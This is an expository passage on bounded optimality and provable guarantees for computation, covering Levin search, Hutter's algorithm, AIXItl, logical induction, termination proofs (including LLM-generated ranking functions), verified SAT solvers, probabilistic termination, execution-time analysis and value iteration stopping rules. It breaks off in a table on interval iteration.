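The schedule also needs a rule for stopping. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops then. If an answer loses a fixed amount of value per second, Russell and Subramanian have the schedule stop when it reaches an aspiration level, which is the quality of the best program's answer at that rate of loss. At a loss of 0.05 per second, the slow reader is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the quick one 0.5, so the level is 0.9. At 0.1 per second, the quick reader is worth more, and the level falls to 0.6. Simon's stopping rule is then optimal up to a constant factor, but setting the level requires first working out what quality the best program would achieve.

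### Objections

Finding the best program may be harder than the task itself. Even for the mail sorter, the method's running time grows with the size of the run times, not just with the number of digits needed to write them down. John Binder showed that any method that can only look up values of P(*t*) needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case, although rounding yields a fully polynomial approximation scheme. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were not ready to name the best program for chess, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for any large class of programs. Finding a good toolbox of heuristics is NP-hard, which also suggests that finding the best program may be hard.

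The designer faces this difficulty before the program runs, so it does not affect the deadline. The designer can search for months on a large computer for a program that will then run for years on a small one. But a guarantee does not require bounded optimality. A designer can prove that a program is good enough by analyzing it alone, without comparing it with every other program as a proof of optimality would require.

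The other objection is that the constant *k* may be huge. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless *k* were enormous, but their definition accepts any *k*. Several famous algorithms that are optimal up to a constant have the same weakness.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a method in 1973 that solves any problem whose answers a program can check, and whose running time is within a constant factor of the fastest program for that problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how it works. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of *l* bits a share 1/2ˡ of the time. (A suitable way of coding programs keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1.) It checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If a program *p* of length *l* finds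 the answer, Levin search finds one within

2ˡ · (running time of *p* + time to check its answer).

The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so complexity theorists can ignore it. If P = NP, for example, some program finds a knapsack packing above a given value in polynomial time whenever one exists. By this bound, Levin search does so too, and anyone could write Levin search today without knowing what the fast program is.

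The constant makes this bound useless in practice. A 100-bit program is only about as long as 12 typed characters, but its constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the program runs in a microsecond, the bound for Levin search is about 40 quadrillion years, and each further bit doubles it. Levin search has still solved some difficult machine-learning problems that have very short solutions.

Levin search never returns an unacceptable answer, but it halts only if an acceptable one exists. The same is true of the program that cycles through knapsack packings in search of 48.

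### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter replaced the large factor with a large additive constant. His algorithm also covers problems whose answers are slow to check, as long as someone can specify the right answer exactly, for instance with a slow program. The algorithm divides the computer's time among three processes.

1. The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for ones which show that some program *p* always gives the same answers as the specification and takes at most *t*ₚ(*x*) steps on input *x*.
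2. The second gets another 10% and computes these time bounds for the input at hand.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then afresh for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

For every program *p* that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to compute *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ.

The factor of 5 arises because the doubling runs take at most 4 · *t*ₚ(*x*) steps in total, on four-fifths of the computer. Hutter illustrates the result with matrix multiplication. The school method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps, and Volker Strassen found one taking on the order of *n*²·⁸¹. Nobody knows whether *n*² log *n* is possible. If a program with that provable bound exists, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower on large enough matrices.

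"Large enough" refers to the constants. If *p* and the formula for its time bound have 100 bits between them, *d*ₚ is 40 · 2¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10³¹. If the proof has 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, *c*ₚ is more than 10³⁰². Hutter calls these bounds tremendous. Storing the proofs already found would confine *c*ₚ to the first input, but no computer would ever finish that input. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a version that runs in time *t*ₚ(*x*) multiplied by about the square of the proof's length. That bound has no term for the exponentially many shorter candidates that a search by length must try first, so it is hard to accept at face value.

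Hutter's algorithm competes only with programs that it can prove correct. This restriction is essential because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that for every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the proof system cannot prove Hutter's algorithm itself correct. Such a proof would establish that the system is free of contradictions, which it cannot do according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A user therefore has to trust the proof system on other grounds.

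### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXI applies the same idea to an agent in an unknown environment. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the weighted sum over all programs is uncomputable. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter also sought a computable version. Ideally, it would take time *t* per decision and do at least as well as every program with the same limit. He thought such an agent might not exist, and settled for one that takes a constant multiple of *t*.

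The result is AIXItl, which Hutter (2007) describes in detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Its designer limits each program to *l* bits and *t* steps per decision, and each proof to *m* bits. Each candidate program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. Before the agent starts, it checks every *m*-bit string as a possible proof and keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its reward. At each decision, it runs each remaining program for *t* steps, sets the estimate of any unfinished program to zero, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

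| Method | Time bound | What the constant means | Does it always halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 2ˡ · (time of *p* + time to check) | About 10³⁰ times slower than a 100-bit program | Only if an acceptable answer exists |
| Hutter's algorithm | 5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to compute *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ | More than 10³⁰² extra steps for a 1,000-bit proof | Yes, if the specification is a program that always halts |
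| AIXItl | Of the order of 2ˡ · *t* per decision, after a set-up of *m*² · 2ᵐ | About 10³⁰ · *t* per decision if *l* is 100 | Yes, at every decision |

AIXItl halts within a time limit that its designer can calculate beforehand, but the limit is too long to be practical. It is guaranteed only to match or beat the provable estimates of its rivals' rewards, which may be far below what they would actually earn. A program that cannot justify its actions with a high estimate ranks low, however well it acts. The agent may also switch programs between decisions, and Hutter compares the resulting difficulty to that of taking over another player's chess game.

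### Proof search has to give something up

Hutter's first process searches for proofs and never stops by itself. Every general proof search has a similar weakness. First-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof, can express that something holds for every object or for at least one. A procedure for testing whether a conclusion follows from premises is sound if it answers "yes" only when the conclusion follows, and complete if it answers "yes" whenever the conclusion follows.

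| Procedure | Sound | Complete | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all possible proofs in order of length until one works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the same, but answer "no proof found" after a billion attempts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always answer "yes" | No | Yes | Yes |

No procedure can be sound, complete and certain to stop. One can write a computer program's rules as premises and "this program halts" as the conclusion, so that the conclusion follows exactly when the program halts. A procedure with all three properties would therefore solve the halting problem.

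A reasoner with a deadline normally gives up completeness, as in the second row. Raising the limit lets it find more proofs, but no computable rule for setting the limit from the length of the question would let it find them all, because the search would then have all three properties. The other option is to use a weaker language. In propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", a program can try every combination of true and false, though the number of combinations doubles with each additional statement.

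### Logical induction

A reasoner can have good evidence for a claim it hasn't proved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is unproven but has held in every case tested. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of doubt, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day while a slower process proves theorems.

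"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a logical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If a sentence and its negation are each priced at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1. A trader is a program that chooses its trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. It exploits the market if, across the outcomes not ruled out by the theorems proved so far, its potential gains grow without limit while its potential losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

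To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders, cap their losses and combine them into one trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day *n* the algorithm searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gains stay below $1. Such prices exist because traders may only react smoothly to prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

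In the limit, the algorithm's probabilities converge and become consistent with one another, and those of theorems approach 1. The algorithm also learns patterns before it can calculate the individual cases. For example, if no efficient algorithm can predict the digits of π, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" for large *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same group, describes logical inductors as outpacing the process that proves the theorems.

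The proof also limits how long some errors can last, but the bound includes a large constant, like Levin's. With its losses capped at $1, the trader in place *k* on the list has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ in the giant trader. The giant trader gains less than $1 and the other traders' weighted losses come to at most $2, so this trader can gain at most 3 · 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. If the trader that sells overpriced pairs is in the hundredth place, the bound still allows a 20-cent error on about 4 × 10³¹ days.

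Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day after which the theorem's probability stays above that level. If there were such a function, we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first is for a proof. The second is for a level below 1 and a day, later than the one the function gives for that level, on which the sentence's probability is not above the level. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its probability tends to a limit below 1, so only the second succeeds. We would always get an answer, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

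The algorithm can still report a probability for any sentence at the end of each day, since each day's calculation is finite, but its users cannot tell in general how far that probability is from its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to reason about.

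## Proving that a program halts and how long it takes

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm have enormous constants because they search over all possible programs. For a particular program, a designer can often prove a far smaller bound by studying its loops. The usual tool is a ranking function, a quantity that decreases with every pass through a loop but cannot decrease for ever.

### Ranking functions and well-founded orders

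The values of a ranking function must come from a well-founded order, meaning one with no endless falling sequence, such as the whole numbers from zero upwards. The positive fractions aren't well-founded. A fraction that starts at 1 and halves with each pass of a loop can keep falling forever, so it doesn't show that the loop ends. Fractions still work if every pass lowers the value by at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01.

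A program halts on every input exactly when it has a ranking function, as *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) notes. If the program makes no random or outside choices, the number of passes remaining is one such function, but computing it generally means running the program. Provers therefore look for simple expressions in the program's variables. For a loop that adds 1 to *x* as long as *x* is less than *n*, *n* − *x* works. It also bounds the time, because it is a whole number that falls by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when it reaches 0, so the number of passes is at most its starting value.

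Some short loops cannot be proved to halt with a linear ranking function. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a loop that runs as long as *x* is positive, and on each pass subtracts *y* from *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. From *x* = 3 and *y* = −2, *x* takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. No expression of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* can serve as a ranking function for this loop. One pass lowers the expression by *ay* − *b*, which must be positive for every *y*, so *a* must be zero and *b* negative. The expression is then *by* + *c*, which drops below zero once *y* is large enough, even if *x* is still positive.

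A two-phase ranking function solves this. −*y* decreases with every pass until *y* becomes positive, and then *x* decreases with every pass. This proves that the loop ends, but finding the number of passes takes a separate calculation. For example, if the loop starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = −100, *x* rises to 5,051 before it starts to fall, and the loop ends after 202 passes.

Another common ranking function is a lexicographic pair. We compare two such pairs by their first entries and, if those are equal, by their second. Suppose a program runs three countdowns, and the user types a new starting number before each. The pair (countdowns left, current count) falls with every pass. When a new countdown starts, the count may jump from 1 to five million, but the pair still falls because fewer countdowns are left. As with a single countdown from a number the user types, the program halts but has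 no time bound.

Li and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that integers can grow without limit. On a real machine, an integer can become too large for its storage and wrap around to a negative value, so a designer has to rule that out separately.

### A search that ends after up to 2ⁿ settings

A satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether some setting of a formula's variables makes all its clauses true. The classic method, named DPLL after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of a clause's parts are false, the remaining part must be true. When a clause becomes false, the solver undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

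Andrici and Ciobâcă (2020), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, wrote such a solver in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program unless it can confirm the programmer's claims about that program. Their main procedure, *solve*, chooses a variable and calls a helper, *step*, which sets the variable and calls *solve* again. The ranking function is a pair, (number of unset variables, 1) for *solve* and (number of unset variables, 0) for *step*. The second entry falls when *solve* calls *step*, and the first falls when *step* sets a variable and calls *solve*. Dafny also confirmed that the solver's answers are always right, so the program is totally correct.

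Each call to *solve* can lead to two more, one for each value of the chosen variable, and both have fewer unset variables. With *n* variables, the search therefore reaches at most 2ⁿ complete settings. The table compares that limit with the average times that Andrici and Ciobâcă measured on random formulas that no setting satisfies.

| Variables | Limit on settings | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 0.13 seconds |
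| 150 | 10⁴⁵ | 3.5 seconds |
| 175 | 5 × 10⁵² | 22 seconds |
| 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 111 seconds |

The limit is useless as a deadline because it allows trillions of years even for 100 variables, while the solver took an average of 0.13 seconds on random formulas of that size. The average time doubles about every ten variables, and at that rate 300 variables would take about 26 hours. Another formula with 100 variables might still take far longer than the average. SAT is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no proof can establish a polynomial time bound for this solver or any other.

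The choice of ranking function also affects the bound. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (Dijkstra and Ahrens, 2026) treats the search as a series of states, so the number of unset variables goes up whenever the solver undoes a guess. The paper's measure is a list with one entry for the stretch before the first guess, one for the stretch between the first and second guesses, and so on. Each entry is the total number of variables minus the number of values the solver has deduced in that stretch. The lower of two lists is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. The table shows the search on the formula with clauses "x", "not x or y" and "not x or not y".

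| Step | Variables set | Unset variables | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Guess that x is true | x | 1 | 2, 2 |
| Deduce that y is true | x, y | 0 | 2, 1 |
| Find a false clause and reverse the guess | not x | 1 | 1, 2 |

A guess leaves the list unchanged and lowers the number of unset variables, and every other step lowers the list. After the last row, the clause "x" is false and no guess is left to reverse, so the solver reports that the formula cannot be true. Dijkstra and Ahrens checked the proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and it holds however the solver chooses guesses. But for 100 variables, the measure has 101¹⁰¹ possible values, so counting them gives a bound above 10²⁰², far worse than 10³⁰. The program they generated from the proof solved nothing larger than a puzzle with 155 variables, mainly because it stores everything in lists it must search from the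 beginning.

### Solvers that learn from conflicts

On the formulas with 200 variables, the unverified solver MiniSat took 0.18 seconds and the Dafny solver took 111. MiniSat uses conflict-driven clause learning. After each dead end, it adds a clause that records the cause, to avoid repeating the mistake. Modern solvers also delete learned clauses and sometimes restart the search, which makes it harder to prove that they halt. *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011) proved total correctness for abstract descriptions of similar solvers.

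IsaSAT is a working solver of this kind with a machine-checked halting proof. It grew out of the Isabelle/HOL framework described in Blanchette, Fleury and Weidenbach's *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality*. According to Fleury's *Verifying Solvers* (2024), the solver may answer "unknown" if its clauses need about 2⁶³ units of memory, more than any computer has, but any other answer is correct. The proof also assumes that the computer always supplies the memory the solver requests.

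Two rival solvers, versat and CreuSAT, have no halting proof, so a run might in principle never end. They are partially correct, which means that any answer they do return is right. A proof guarantees this when they report that no setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and they check any setting they find before returning it.

Restarts show how much extra work the halting proof takes. In a solver like CreuSAT, a restart is a single instruction to undo every guess. If a solver restarted at fixed intervals, it might never get far enough to finish, so Fleury's version includes a counter that steadily lengthens the intervals. Once an interval exceeds the longest possible search, the solver must finish. Fleury also had to prove that the counter never overflows.

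The proof did not make IsaSAT slower than its rivals, CreuSAT and versat. Given half an hour for each problem from the 2015 SAT Competition, IsaSAT solved 305, CreuSAT 224 and versat 122. But IsaSAT has finished last in the competition itself, where most entrants are unverified. Its halting proof also gives no useful limit on how long it will take to solve a particular formula.

### Automatic termination provers

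Writing the Dafny solver took a year and a half of part-time work. Automatic termination provers try to find the halting argument themselves, usually by fixing the form of the ranking function and solving for its coefficients. For example, suppose a loop adds 1 to *x* while *x* is less than *n*, and the template is *an* + *bx* + *c*. Each pass changes the template's value by *b*, so setting *b* = −1 makes it fall by 1. The value must also be at least zero whenever *x* < *n*, and *a* = 1 with *c* = 0 ensures that. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko devised a method that finds a linear ranking function for a linear loop whenever one exists.

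If a template fails, the prover can try another with more phases or more entries. It cannot try them all, so it may fail to prove that a halting program halts. On the hardest programs in Li and colleagues' tests, AProVE returned "maybe", UAutomizer returned "unknown", FreqTerm returned "no candidate", and several attempts ran out of time or memory. None of these results means that the program loops forever. To prove that it does, a prover must describe an infinite run, which another tool can check. A designer who gets "unknown" has to simplify the loop, supply a ranking function by hand or add a counter.

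Provers are complicated programs and may contain errors. *CeTA* (2012) reduces this risk with a separate checker for the proofs they produce. Its developers proved in Isabelle/HOL that whenever the checker accepts a step, the prover has correctly applied the halting technique used in that step.

### Letting a neural network guess

A ranking function can come from any source, because a checker can reject a bad one. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) trains a small neural network as the ranking function and then proves that its output drops by at least a fixed amount between passes. The fixed amount is essential because the output is a real number, which could otherwise keep falling forever by ever smaller amounts. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies the idea to hardware designs and reports that it scales better than traditional symbolic methods, although verifying the networks takes most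 of the computing time.

Language models can also judge directly whether a program halts. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 verification competition SV-COMP. Under the competition's scoring, a correct "halts" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "runs forever" earns 1 point if it comes with a valid description of an infinite run, and "unknown" earns nothing. When the researchers sampled ten answers per program and treated any disagreement as "unknown", GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the specialized prover that won the competition, scored higher.

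These scores measure the models' judgement but don't guarantee that a program halts, because a verdict of "halts" came without a proof. The models were also worse at supporting their verdicts than at reaching them. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that runs for ever, its description of the infinite run passed the check only 41% of the time.

Li and colleagues instead have the language model fill marked gaps in the program with a ranking function and claims that the function decreases and stays above its lower limit. Their system, RAINFALL, then makes three checks.

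- The model has not changed the program. For the loop that subtracts *y* from *x*, one reply subtracted 1 instead, which makes halting easy to prove but for the wrong program.
- The claims are complete. Another reply omitted the claim that *x* falls in the second phase, and a loop that never ends could satisfy the rest.
- The claims are true. UAutomizer tries to prove them and often returns a counterexample if they are false.

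If a check fails, the model gets details of the failure and tries again, up to five times. On one set of 170 programs, the checks reported 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively. The table gives results on 358 C programs, all of which halt. RAINFALL and LOOPY used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Tool | Approach | Programs proved to halt |
|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | Language model, checker and feedback | 333 (93%) |
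| LOOPY | Language model and checker, no feedback | 314 (88%) |
| PROTON | Symbolic prover with a small language model | 311 (87%) |
| UAutomizer | Symbolic prover | 283 (79%) |
| AProVE | Symbolic prover | 282 (79%) |

After the model's first reply, RAINFALL had proved that 302 programs halt, and after the second, 321. Together with PROTON, it covered 346. Three of the failures had valid ranking functions that the checker, UAutomizer, could verify in ten minutes but not in the one minute allowed. Each program has a single loop. The programs are public, so the model may have seen some in training, which could inflate the success rate but cannot make a false proof pass the checks.

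Several systems that write verified code face the same task. *AutoACSL* (2026) uses conventional analysis to find the decreasing quantity in a recursive function, then passes it to the language model, because models often fail to infer it from the code alone. In the proof language Lean, every ordinary function must halt, because a function that never returns could be used to prove a false statement. *WybeCoder* (2026) therefore requires an explicit decreasing quantity for loops in the programs it generates.

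A halting proof from any of these tools may not show how long the program will run. A rival tool, LIFT, uses the language model to generate a limit on the number of loop iterations instead of a ranking function. That limit is closer to what someone with a deadline needs. LIFT succeeded on 140 of 170 programs, while RAINFALL succeeded on 161 using ranking functions.

### Programs that toss coins

Suppose a counter starts at 10, and each step lowers it by 1 with probability 3/4 and raises it by 1 otherwise. The program stops when the counter reaches zero. The counter isn't a ranking function, because it sometimes rises, but it falls by an average of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per step.

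A quantity like this is a ranking supermartingale. It never drops below zero, and until the program stops, each step lowers it by at least some fixed ε on average, whatever has happened before. If its starting value is *Y*₀ and the program takes *T* steps, then

E[*T*] ≤ *Y*₀/ε,

a result that *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states in a general form. The average total fall is at least ε for each step taken, and it cannot exceed *Y*₀, because the quantity never goes below zero. For the counter the bound is 10/0.5 = 20 steps. Here it is exact, because the average fall is exactly 1/2 and the counter always ends at zero.

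There is no upper limit on the number of steps a run can take, because the counter can rise any number of times in a row. For example, the chance that it rises a thousand times in a row is (1/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero.

With a fair coin, the counter still reaches zero with probability one, but the average number of steps is infinite. Halting with probability one is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a finite average number of steps, which is weaker than a time bound.

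An average of 20 steps implies only that at most a fifth of runs last 100 steps or more. Because each step changes the counter by at most 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random quantities, gives a much better limit. For *n* above 20, the probability of more than *n* steps is at most

exp(−(*n*/2 − 10)²/(2*n*)),

which is below 0.04% for *n* = 100. A designer who stops the program after 100 steps gets a fixed time bound and loses fewer than one run in 2,900, provided that the tosses are independent and really have these probabilities. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) presents the first method for deriving limits of this kind from linear ranking supermartingales.

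The same paper shows that an algorithm can find such a supermartingale in polynomial time even if an opponent controls some of the program's choices, but that questions about how long the program runs are PSPACE-hard. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) extends the approach to several quantities compared in order, which suits programs with nested loops. Searching for these also takes polynomial time if the program uses only linear arithmetic.

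### From passes to costs

Counting passes bounds the running time only if the work in each pass is also bounded. Automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA) adds up the work for a whole program. It borrows from physics, treating data as a store of energy that the program uses as it runs. Suppose a function goes through a list and takes three steps for each element, with each step using one unit of energy. If every element carries *q* units, the function always has enough energy when *q* is at least 3, so a list of *n* elements takes at most 3*n* steps.

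The analysis attaches these amounts to the types of the data, treats them as unknowns and collects an inequality for each operation in the code. An ordinary solver for linear constraints then finds the smallest values that satisfy the inequalities. Grosen (2023) stresses in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* that the constraints are linear even when the bound is not. For instance, a simple sorting method may compare every pair of elements once. Giving each pair one unit yields a bound of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 elements. This bound is quadratic in *n*, but the only unknown is the number of units per pair.

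*Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016) derives polynomial bounds for programs in OCaml, a widely used language, including functions that take other functions as inputs. *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025) studies how to track the energy that one part of a program leaves for another, which is necessary to keep such bounds tight. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) instead uses Hoare logic, a system for proving what holds before and after each instruction.

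An analysis limited to polynomial bounds will find none for a backtracking SAT solver. It also assumes that each operation takes a fixed time. The OCaml paper notes that more advanced models of running time account for caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, but that no automatic method exists for deriving bounds with these models.

### From costs to seconds

Worst-case execution-time analysis turns a bound on the number of passes a loop makes into a bound in seconds. The hard part is justifying a limit on the processor cycles each pass takes. If a loop makes at most 1,000 passes of at most 40 cycles each, a processor running at 100 million cycles a second finishes it within 0.4 milliseconds.

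*Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) sets out what its method assumes about the processor:

- each instruction takes a constant time, except for conditional jumps,
- the time an instruction takes does not depend on the instructions around it,
- the contents of the cache are fixed before the run or loaded at points known in advance, and
- the program does not wait for outside devices.

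A few older designs, such as the ARM7TDMI family, come close to this. On a processor with several cores, one program can delay another by using the memory they share.

When an instruction's time varies, assuming the longest can underestimate the total time on processors that reorder instructions. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. In the example below, the processor has a memory unit and an arithmetic unit, and each takes the first instruction that is ready. Loading A takes one cycle if the data are in the cache and three if not.

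| Instruction | Unit | Cycles when A is in the cache | Cycles when A is not in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load A | Memory | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| B, which needs A | Arithmetic | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 |
| C, ready at cycle 2 | Arithmetic | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| D, which needs C | Memory | 6 to 11 | 3 to 8 |

The faster load makes the whole sequence take 11 cycles instead of 8, because B then occupies the arithmetic unit just before C is ready. A safe analysis has to cover both cases, and 30 such loads could produce a billion combinations. *Computing Execution Times with eXecution Decision Diagrams* (2022) addresses processors that execute instructions out of order, and *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) concerns scheduling that avoids such timing anomalies.

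### Reasoners with limited memory and messages

A designer can also apply these limits to the reasoning itself. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues used model checking to determine whether agents that reason with if-then rules can reach a given conclusion within set limits on time, memory and communication. In model checking, a program examines every state that a finite model can reach.

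Suppose the rules are "P and Q imply R", "S and T imply U", and "R and U imply V", and the aim is to derive V. In one step, an agent can load one of the facts P, Q, S, and T into its memory, apply a rule, or copy a fact from another agent. A new fact may overwrite an old one.

| Agents | Memory per agent | Messages allowed | Fewest steps to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 facts | 0 | Impossible |
| 1 | 3 facts | 0 | 7 |
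| 2 | 2 facts | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2 facts | 1 | 5 |

A single agent with room for two facts can derive R or U, but it has to erase one to derive the other. Adding a second agent that can send one message solves this problem and saves two steps, because the agents work in parallel. The table shows what the agents can achieve with the best choice of steps. To guarantee that they derive V in five steps, the designer must fix the order in which they act or use the model checker to confirm that every permitted order succeeds.

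Limited memory makes the number of states finite, so the model checker always halts, but the number of states grows quickly. If there are 100 possible facts and an agent can hold ten, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to fill its memory, and about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to fill the memories of two such agents.

Later logics from the same group cover teams that act on a fixed budget against opponents. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) cites several of these logics. If agents can also produce resources, for example by recharging a battery, their budgets may grow without limit and the number of states is no longer finite. In 2014 Alechina, Logan and colleagues presented a logic that allows this and for which model checking is still decidable.

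## Proved stopping rules, checkable answers and fallbacks

A designer can prove all three promises together for a program that plans in a Markov decision process with a discount factor γ below 1. The usual program is value iteration, which solved the token games above by looking one move further ahead on each pass. Here each pass replaces the value *v*(*s*) of every state *s* with

max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)],

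where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving to *s*′, and the sum covers all states *s*′. The values approach the best achievable ones but usually never reach them, so the program needs a rule for stopping.

### A stopping rule with a proof

The standard rule stops the program after the first pass that changes every state's value by less than

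ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

The program then picks the action in each state that looks best according to the final values. From any starting state, the value of this policy is within ε of the best possible value.

1. Suppose two sets of values differ by at most *d* in any state. After one pass on each, they differ by at most γ*d*, because averaging and taking a maximum cannot widen a difference, and the pass multiplies later values by γ.
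2. If the last pass changed the values by at most *d*, further passes would change them by at most γ*d*, then γ²*d*, and so on, which adds up to γ*d*/(1 − γ). Under the rule this sum is below ε/2, so the final values are within ε/2 of the best achievable.
3. Now imagine further passes that use only the chosen policy's actions. The first is identical to an ordinary pass, so it changes the values by at most γ*d*, and all the changes again add up to less than ε/2. These passes approach the policy's true value.
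4. The policy's true value and the best value are both within ε/2 of the final values, so they are within ε of each other.

A machine that earns 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has a true value of 10, and successive passes give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, a program that stopped once the value changed by less than 0.1 would return 9.11, an error almost nine times the tolerance. The proved rule stops only once the change is below 0.0056, and it returns 9.954.

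The program is also certain to meet the rule in bounded time. If the first pass changes no value by more than 1, the *n*th further pass changes no value by more than γⁿ. With ε = 0.1, the program needs at most 50 further passes for γ = 0.9, 756 for γ = 0.99 and 9,898 for γ = 0.999. If all values start at zero, the first pass changes them by at most the largest reward, so a designer can calculate these limits before the run. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

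Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, checked the main argument by machine. They proved that some pass always satisfies the stopping test if γ is strictly between 0 and 1, and that the resulting policy is within ε of the best. They also proved that a related method, policy iteration, finds a best policy exactly. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to better actions, and repeats until nothing changes. Each new policy is better than the last, and there are only finitely many policies, so the method must stop. With ten states and four actions in each, it can go through at most about a million policies. These theorems cover mathematical descriptions of the two methods, not executable programs.

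### When small changes mislead

Many safety questions involve no discounting, such as how likely a robot is to reach its charger, however long that takes. Value iteration can compute this probability by starting with a value of 1 for success and 0 for every other state, then looking one step further ahead on each pass. But with γ = 1 the threshold in the stopping rule is zero, so model checkers have commonly stopped when a pass changes the values by less than a small tolerance.

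Suppose a process stays in its current state with probability 0.99998 and moves to success or failure with probability 0.00001 each, so the true probability of eventual success is 0.5. The first pass raises the estimate from 0 to 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that change is small enough for the program to stop and return 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the program runs for about 115,000 passes and returns 0.45, which is off by 50,000 times the tolerance.

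Established tools have made this mistake. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran the model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small decision process in which the highest probability of success is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to one in a hundred million improved the answer to 0.7497, but the output didn't show how far off either number was.

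### Closing in from above and below

Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice. One run starts every undecided state at 0, and the other starts them at 1. A pass never raises a low estimate above the true value or lowers a high estimate below it, so the true value always lies between the two. The table shows the two runs on the slow process.

| Passes | Lower limit | Upper limit |
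|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| 50,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 200,000 | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 460,000 | 0.49995 | 0.50005 |

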